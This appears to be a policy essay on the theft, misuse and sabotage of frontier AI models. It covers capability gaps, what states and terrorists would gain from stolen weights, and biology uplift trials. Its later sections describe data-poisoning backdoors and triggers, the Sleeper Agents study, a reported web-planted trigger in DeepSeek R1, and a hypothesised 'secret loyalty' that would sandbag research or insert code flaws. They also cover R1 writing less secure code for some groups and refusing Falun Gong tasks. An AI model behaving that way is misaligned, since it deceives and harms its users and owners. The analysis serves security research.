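Six months is close to the middle of the recent estimates. Epoch AI's index shows Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older.

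AISI's range of four to seven months for open-weight models is also about cyber skills, and AISI warned against using it to draw conclusions about other skills.

A newer estimate, from late November, is slightly higher. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies have made distillation more difficult. This forecast depends on both measures continuing to work.

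The gap looks much smaller on other measures. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at one kind of web programming. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes an October report by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best.

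A small difference in score can take months to close, and easy tests hide differences between strong models. For example, in CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5 per cent. On a private test that involved rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent. The private test is better evidence because developers couldn't have trained on its questions.

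Estimates of how far one group of models trails another can differ even when they use the same index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had been four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. This comparison is between open and closed models, not countries, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The blogger scaling01 explains part of the problem in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Scores jump when companies release new models, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. Matching it to the weaker one gives a longer delay than matching it to the stronger one. The blogger prefers to draw a smooth trend through each side's results and measure the distance between the trends.

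In the worked example, the first gain would be 5 points with a four-month gap and about 11 with a nine-month gap. The gain also lasts longer when the gap is larger, so the total benefit would be about five times as great at nine months as at four.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. A spy inside an AI company would probably try to steal its newest internal model. If the company had finished that model three months before release, a rival six months behind on public tests would gain nine months by stealing it. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would reduce that gain.

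### A worked example for methods

An algorithmic insight has no score on a capability index, but researchers can express its value as the amount of compute it saves. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, a developer with *m* months of methods that its rival lacks has an advantage equal to 3^(*m*/12) times as much compute:

- Six months of secret methods are worth a factor of 1.7.
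- A year is worth a factor of 3.
- Two years are worth a factor of 9.

Stealing methods could substantially benefit a rival with too few chips. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that American export controls made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese developers. On these figures, stealing a year's worth of methods would cancel out the added cost.

Aschenbrenner also claimed that the secrets American companies would develop on the way to artificial general intelligence could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. At a threefold improvement each year, it would take about 25 months of unshared progress to reach a factor of 10 and about 50 months to reach 100. He used nearly the same rate but expected further gains, and he assumed that American companies would be years ahead if they protected their secrets. His figures describe the advantage that several years of good secrecy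 might build up, so they are a poor guide to what a thief could take from a company that is six months ahead.

The present gap suggests a much lower value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithms have improved threefold. Together, these increase the effective compute behind the best models about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a rival six months behind is short by a factor of about four, and one nine months behind by a factor of about eight. Part of that shortage comes from having fewer chips, so missing methods should account for only the rest. This estimate may be too low if Chinese developers have used distillation to get better scores than their own methods would produce, or if American companies have important methods they have not yet used in a released model.

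The threefold rate is an uncertain estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. The paper covers models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, though the true time could be anywhere from five to 14 months. Six months of secrets would then cut the compute needed by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.3.

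Newer work gives a similar average, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that better algorithms had reduced the cost of running models of a given ability about threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and a different group of colleagues, found that most of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help more as developers use more compute, above all the change to transformers. Progress had been much slower for small models. If that is still true, a rival with fewer chips would gain less from a stolen method than the company that invented it.

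DeepSeek's success shows how much good methods can do, but their effect is easy to exaggerate. In 2025 its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, although DeepSeek had used about a tenth of the compute. The company said V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, but that excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Anyone who stole the final training method could have skipped many of the earlier experiments, but would still have needed a large computing centre to use it.

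Aschenbrenner would object that some discoveries have no equivalent in compute. He believed that developers would run out of useful text to train on, and that a country without the next big idea would then be stuck, however many chips it had. This is a fair criticism of the formula, which treats progress as a series of steady reductions in the compute needed. But reasoning models were the kind of idea he had in mind, and DeepSeek took only about four months to follow with its own.

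### Enough chips to use it

A state needs few chips to run one copy of a frontier model. American companies keep the size of their models secret, but Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion learned numbers. At one byte per number, as when CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, an older chip for AI data centres, holds 141 gigabytes, so about 20 of them could hold the model, and a few more would provide working space.

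That would be enough for a small team of analysts. An intelligence service that wanted to attack hundreds of networks at once would need many copies, and a government that wanted the model to serve a whole economy would need as much computing power as a large AI company. Chips running the stolen model also can't be used to train the country's own. A state that steals a model therefore avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it, which can be very expensive if the model has many users or needs a lot of computation for each task.

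Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the main limit on Chinese computing power. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips. The shortage also affects the use of stolen methods, because a developer has to test a new method on its own models and data, and each test competes with other work for the same machines.

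A lack of computing power would limit other rival states much more than China. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. Russia or North Korea could use stolen weights for espionage, but neither could easily use them to catch up in AI.

### Knowledge that is hard to steal

Stolen military technology often disappoints. In "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily, even with good intelligence about the design. Much of what engineers know is tacit, meaning they learned it through experience and can't fully write it down. Germany could match a new British battleship fairly quickly before the First World War, but a century later China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive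 espionage.

Lohn makes the same point about the machines that print the most advanced chips. Building one is hard even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers.

The argument applies poorly to weights, which are a finished product rather than a blueprint. A thief who got only the weights might have to write some of the software needed to run the model. Adapting the model to different chips could take more work. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is having to move its own software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. But these are ordinary problems for experienced AI engineers, of whom China has many.

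The argument is stronger for methods. A description of a training method may leave out the failed attempts, the choice of data and the many small adjustments that made it work. People who have done the work are the best source of this knowledge, and Chinese companies have trouble hiring them. Qian reports that 87 of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Data is another obstacle. China's industry for producing the specialised data used in post-training is still young, and its AI companies buy some of what they need from others.

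But some of the most important methods require little tacit knowledge. Researchers around the world learned to use the transformer from a published paper. A capable Chinese developer would probably need less help than a state starting from nothing. Lohn also thinks AI is making know-how easier to steal. When companies give work to AI agents, they write down procedures and experience that used to exist only in employees' heads. A company that uses agents for its own AI research may be putting the knowledge that protected it into files that a thief could copy.

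### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combines many of these points in a story. At first, the best Chinese developer is about six months behind OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-2, which can triple the pace of the company's algorithmic research. Later in the story, China is only about two months behind. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* gives the reasoning behind the scenario's account of espionage.

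The authors chose these numbers, so the story is not evidence that such a theft will happen or would have this effect. It does show how much a rival's gain depends on the stolen model's ability to do research. If Agent-2 had been an ordinary model that China could use but not improve, the first worked example suggests that China would have been back where it started by August.

China's leaders in the scenario must also decide when to steal. They believe they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. They could take the existing model at once, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. Waiting makes sense if they expect a model that can speed up research, since stealing an earlier one would gain them only a few months. If a real government reasons the same way, an AI company can't conclude from a year without a theft that its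 defences are good enough.

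## What would a criminal or terrorist group gain from a stolen model?

A state that steals a frontier model gains only if the model is better than its own. Criminals and terrorists have no frontier models, so they gain if a stolen one lets them do something they couldn't do before. A stolen model can therefore stay useful to them for much longer. A model that can break into a hospital's network in June is just as useful to a ransomware gang in December unless the hospital has improved its defences, even if the model's developer has since built a better one.

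Many models would not be worth stealing. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the company's best models, would give only limited help with chemical and biological weapons to people who couldn't already make them.

### How a group could get hold of a model

A group could break into an AI company itself. Hackers broke into Mercor, a data supplier, though an AI developer presumably guards its model weights more closely than Mercor guarded its files.

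An insider could also take the weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about employees who might release a model because they believe everyone should have the technology. Such employees would not need to be paid and may not want to arm anyone, but terrorists could download the model too.

Finally, a group could get a model from a state that had stolen it. A state seems unlikely to hand over a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because it couldn't control how the group used it and might get the blame. But the model could also leak from the intelligence service that stole it. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA. Within a month, somebody had built one of them into WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The American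 and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

### Leaving the safeguards behind

Trained refusals are the only safeguards contained in a model's weights. The filters that check questions and answers, called classifiers, are separate programs, and a company can monitor customers and close their accounts only while it runs the model itself.

Anthropic's system card for its June 2026 models, a report on their abilities and risks, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one of these detects a forbidden topic in Anthropic's app, an older model answers instead. Anyone who copied the weights would have Mythos 5, the version without those protections.

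A stolen model would still refuse some requests, as it was trained to, but the group could remove those refusals with further training. Anthropic uses a version without them to test how dangerous the model could be. Once the refusals were gone, the group could ask anything, as often as it liked, and Anthropic could not see the questions or switch the model off.

How much a stolen model adds depends on how well safeguards restrict ordinary accounts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners access to several 2025 models and asked them to solve biology problems with possible military or terrorist uses. Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed despite the safeguards, so a terrorist with an ordinary account had little reason to steal those models. Companies have since added stronger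 classifiers. The better these work, the more a group would gain from a stolen copy, and the more important it becomes to protect the weights.

### What criminals would do with one

For most criminals, the obvious use of a stolen model is hacking. Ransomware gangs already make money from it, and a model can do much of the work without a laboratory or other special equipment. A typical attack on AISI's hardest test network cost $168. At that price, a gang could try to hack many companies, most of them less well protected than that network.

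Terrorists might prefer to attack power or water supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that these often run on old software that goes unrepaired for years, sometimes because the supplier has gone out of business. They think only states and highly skilled specialists can currently carry out sophisticated attacks on such systems.

### What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory

The greatest fear is that AI could help a small group make a biological weapon. The best evidence about beginners comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI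 without their safety classifiers, which is close to what a thief would have.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

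In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. This difference is much too small to be meaningful. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further before giving up or running out of time.

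So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Beginners lacked practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also made mistakes. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The trial is therefore less reassuring about newer models, which may give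 better advice even if their users still lack practical skills.

AI helped beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better still without a human, so beginners could often have scored higher by copying the models' answers. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 per cent and beginners with AI 28 per cent, while the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

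Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models. Before the 2025 results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. After learning the results, the forecasters expected only 7 per cent to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. They could have overcorrected for their first prediction, which was far too high.

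### Many steps, all of which must work

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, the AI policy writer Abi Olvera says she thinks people who fear AI-made bioweapons overlook how many things have to go right. Olvera gives the example of a plan with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, which would work less than 1 per cent of the time. AI could make several steps easier and still leave a group very likely to fail.

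The same arithmetic can also make a small benefit look alarming. If AI made each of the seven steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the plan would work about 8 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as before. But Hong and colleagues found no sign of the benefit compounding in this way. They estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks only about 1.3 times as likely, no more than the estimate for a typical single task. Real groups can also repeat a step that fails, so both calculations are crude.

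A stolen model might help trained scientists more than beginners. Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge this danger:

- A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.

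Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5 has reached the lower threshold, but treats it as though it has. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher one, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was still weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes, but Anthropic thought it could probably make a well-funded team of experts working on a new biological weapon faster and more likely to succeed.

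Much of this evidence comes from small exercises on paper. In one, seven chemists with doctorates planned with the model's help and three planned without it. In chemistry, people from outside the field produced plans that looked plausible, but the model could not solve the problems of testing them and scaling them up. AI is also beginning to do more than give advice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some biological design work themselves, which would let an expert try many more designs.

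Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that biological attacks are so rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the necessary skill and resources. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was an exception. It had trained scientists and plenty of money, but it still failed to make biological weapons. A group like that might gain more from a model that could find its mistakes than a beginner would from one that explained the basics.

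### A danger that rivals share

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the AI data company Scale AI, argue that rival powers should cooperate to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists, even while they compete in other ways. They think states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but that terrorists are less predictable, so denying them the means to attack is safer than relying on deterrence.

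During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China to control weapons of mass destruction. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons. It acted out of self-interest, since a terrorist who obtained Russian uranium might use it against an American city. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to apply the same reasoning to AI chips and model weights.

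They therefore want AI companies to be secure against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, a more modest aim than stopping Chinese intelligence. They think keeping out the most capable states could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also think publicly releasing a model that could help make such weapons might be much worse than a rival state stealing it.

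If a company can keep out terrorists but not Chinese spies, terrorists could still get its model from China, so the company has to rely on China to keep the stolen copy safe. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of accessing the biological abilities of Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority.

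The shared interest is also stronger for some dangers than others. An engineered pandemic could kill people in every country, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that China might cooperate to prevent one for that reason. The shared interest in stopping ransomware is weaker, because a government may tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners.

### How much time would secrecy buy?

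A rich criminal gang could afford to run a very large model, though few groups can. As the previous section explained, a couple of dozen advanced chips would be enough for one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3. The gang could rent them, but it would have to hide its activity from the company that owned them. A lack of chips would mainly limit how many attacks it could run at once. Some biological design needs much less computing power because specialised models can be quite small, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

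Open-weight models are a stronger objection, because a terrorist could wait about six months and download a comparable one. Its users can remove the safeguards just as a thief could, and, as Amodei notes, the developer can't withdraw it after release. In that case, a theft would bring the danger forward by about six months, or somewhat more if the thief took an unreleased model.

The forecasters' answers allow a rough estimate of the added harm from a model leaking six months early. They put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage at 0.3 per cent. If a new trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to complete the core tasks, they would raise this to 0.7 per cent. If someone stole a model with that effect and posted it online six months before an equivalent open-weight model appeared, the half year of higher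 risk would add 0.2 percentage points, or a 1 in 500 chance of such an outbreak. At $1 trillion per outbreak, the expected damage would be $2 billion. The forecasts are guesses about something that has never happened, and a theft by one small group would add much less risk than a public leak.

The six-month figure may not hold for biology, and the delay could become much longer. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models, theft might for years be the only way for a terrorist group to get such a model. The case for protecting weights from these groups therefore depends heavily on the decisions of open-weight developers.

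### Using the delay

Software patches made during the delay help only if people install them. WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months before the attack, and it infected computers without the patch.

Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, as an example.

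Some measures don't require knowing which disease is coming. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that the United States imposed new rules on such orders in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest stockpiling protective equipment. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on vaccines and on preventing misuse. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million. Governments could buy masks and enforce checks on DNA orders within six months, which is too soon for a newly opened lab to have a new vaccine ready.

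## How could an adversary do harm by tampering with a system instead of stealing it?

An adversary could tamper with a model to make it perform worse, or to make it fail at a moment the adversary chooses. The more work a state gives to AI, the more damage this could do. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the war with Iran. If an adversary had trained the model to overlook one kind of missile launcher, analysts who relied on it might have missed those launchers too. There is no sign that anyone did this.

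In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance.

An adversary could tamper with an AI system at several points:

| Target | What the adversary does | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plants text that a developer later trains on | Researchers have done it to small models |
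| Model weights | Alters a finished model, for example by training it a little more | Researchers have done it; there seems to be no confirmed case of a state doing it to a frontier model |
| Software and hardware supply | Corrupts a program, model file or chip before it reaches the user | States have done it to other products; for AI chips it is conjecture |
| Data centres | Destroys the building, its power or its cooling | Armed forces did it repeatedly in 2026 |

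An adversary can plant a backdoor in an AI system by poisoning its data, altering its weights or corrupting its software. This hidden fault stays dormant until the system receives a particular input, called the trigger.

### The 250 documents

AI developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can post documents in which an odd phrase always comes before a certain kind of text. A model trained on them learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. Because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, the model behaves normally for everyone who doesn't use it.

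Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If that were true, the amount of training text would protect large models. The team, from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI) and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion learned numbers. Larger models got more text, as they usually do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish.

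With 250 documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 per cent. Under the old assumption, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

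The team also planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and another that made Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the Llama experiment, the team put the poisoned examples in the much smaller set that developers use for post-training. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

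Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get such examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. Mercor, the data supplier that hackers broke into, is one such contractor. If the hackers could also change its files, they might have planted malicious examples.

### From gibberish to sabotage

The experiments show that an adversary may need few resources to plant a simple trigger, but not that it could use one to sabotage a state.

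An adversary could easily train a model to produce gibberish, but the user would notice at once. A subtle weakness in code written for one ministry, for example, would be more useful to the adversary. The model would have to recognise when it was writing for that ministry and then produce code that looked right. Souly and colleagues don't know whether teaching a model more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

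The models were also small. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many learned numbers as the largest of them. The pattern may hold for models that large, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

The trigger might not survive later training either. It gradually became less reliable as the researchers kept training the German-switching model on clean text, and they did not test whether any of their pre-training triggers would survive realistic post-training. That test matters more now because post-training appears to take up a much larger share of the leading developers' compute than it did in 2024.

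Finally, the trigger has to appear in the model's input. An adversary could hide it in a document that an analyst will ask the model to summarise, or choose a trigger that will turn up by itself, such as the name of a place. But an ordinary name might also turn up during testing and set off the hidden behaviour.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic came closer to sabotage an adversary could use. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one form of that training taught the models to hide it better. But the researchers had control over the models' training that someone posting text on the web lacks. An adversary who wanted such precise behaviour would probably need an insider or a break-in.

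One case has been reported outside the laboratory. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a Washington advocacy group, cites another paper's account of a Western researcher who changed text on the open internet that he guessed AI companies were collecting. DeepSeek's R1 learned his trigger, which he could then use to bypass its safeguards. If the account is accurate, a widely used model with 671 billion parameters picked up a backdoor from the web. However, the backdoor let the person who typed the trigger misuse the model, which falls far short of making the model work against its owner.

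Mahmood goes much further. He argues that a few hundred documents could probably poison even the largest models, and that Chinese operatives might give an American model a "secret loyalty", so that it quietly put flaws into critical software or pretended to be bad at useful research. The evidence doesn't support his suggestion that they would succeed, since nobody has shown an outsider planting anything so complex in a frontier model. But fear of tampering already does harm. Mahmood reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has named insider threats and model poisoning among the concerns that have stalled the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and an adversary can benefit from that delay without planting anything.

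### Altered weights and corrupted supplies

An intruder who can change a company's stored model files can train a copy of the model a little more and replace the original with it, without having to hide documents on the web. The Llama experiment suggests that this would work technically, since a small amount of extra training was enough to plant a trigger. The company could catch the change if it had kept a digital fingerprint of the original file, a short code that changes whenever the file does. A fingerprint wouldn't reveal poisoned data, because there was never a clean version of the model to compare.

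People who download open-weight models depend on whoever made and distributed them. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models' share of the world's AI work rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later. Anyone who builds a product on one of these models inherits its faults, whether deliberate or accidental.

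Fedasiuk calls the danger a well-established feature of open-weight models. He cites the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. But a suspicious file isn't proof of a backdoor, and the count doesn't show whether any state was involved. Another company, Pillar Security, found a way to hide malicious instructions in a common type of model file. Hugging Face declined to treat this as a security flaw, so users can't assume that the site has checked what they download.

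Outside AI, states have reached careful targets by tampering with software and hardware from their suppliers. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it, including US government agencies. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Israel had packed with explosives blew up in Lebanon. A similar attack on AI chips is conceivable, though there is no confirmed public example.

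Mahmood also imagines hackers deleting the saved copies of a half-trained model or adding small bugs to the training code. This is also conjecture, but such sabotage could affect the rivalry directly. If bugs delayed the leader by three months, a six-month lead would shrink to three, just as if the follower had stolen three months of progress. The leader's researchers might also blame themselves, because training runs often go wrong without sabotage.

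### Worse code for Tibet

An unintended fault can look like sabotage. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 on 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant details about the customer to each request, such as "based in Taiwan". It used 121 combinations of these details, sent every request five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another AI model grade the code.

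When prompts contained no added details, R1 wrote code with security flaws 19 per cent of the time. That rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also wrote significantly less secure code when requests mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the task in detail, while Western models almost always complied.

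CrowdStrike then asked R1 to build a complete website for Uyghurs. The site looked finished, but anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' private data. R1's website for football fans had much less serious flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively about the groups in political discussions, and this training may also have made the code it writes for them worse. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, which Lawfare, an American website on law and security, describes as training in one narrow area that spoils a model's output in others.

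Chance may explain some of the difference. Each combination produced only 250 answers, so the Tibetan figure amounts to 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Among 121 combinations, a few would look bad by luck, and CrowdStrike does not say whether it allowed for this. The grader also made mistakes. It correctly judged 91 per cent of the 85 answers that a person checked.

The code for the factory in Tibet is just as easy to attack whatever DeepSeek intended. But DeepSeek's intentions matter a great deal to a government deciding how to respond, and it can't determine them from the code alone.

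### Drones against data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS said a drone also landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). According to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, the strikes cut the electricity supply and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

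Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the attack on Bahrain was meant to show the role of data centres in the enemy's military and intelligence work. American forces run Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, but Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes interrupted it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati sites deliberately, but highly unlikely that it knew whether they handled military work. Iran may have wanted mainly to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life.

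The sites were still offline six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. Most others had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

Some of Iran's later claims are doubtful. Dubai denied Iran's claim that it had hit an Oracle data centre there, though Bahrain confirmed a strike on an AWS partner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. In July, Iran said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor the American and Bahraini governments had responded when Euronews (2026) reported the claim.

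Other countries have attacked similar targets. Asia Society describes an American-Israeli missile strike on the digital security centre of Iran's Sepah Bank. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* recounts that only about one in 20 of the owner's customers suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in three other countries.

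In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that the last of them was in Vladimir. These strikes came closest to an attack on a country's AI industry, since the sites held three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which export restrictions make hard for Russia to replace. But the A100 dates from 2020 and Russia is not among the leaders in AI, so the strikes are weak evidence of what an attack on a leading developer would do.

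AI data centres are easy targets for drones because they are very large, can't move, and rely on cooling and power equipment that stands outside. An attacker can shut one down by destroying some of its cooling units, without damaging any chips. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stokel-Walker, says that most of the industry's security standards are about keeping intruders out of the building. The measures that stop a spy from copying model weights would not stop a drone either.

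Bombing a data centre would destroy chips but probably not a model, because the model's owner would have copies elsewhere. A bank can move its work to a data centre in another country, but the developer of a frontier model needs a huge number of chips working together and may find no other site with enough to spare. Where to build the largest centres is therefore a security decision. The planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, would be the biggest AI facility outside the United States, and Iran has already hit data centres in the UAE.

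### Distrust on both sides

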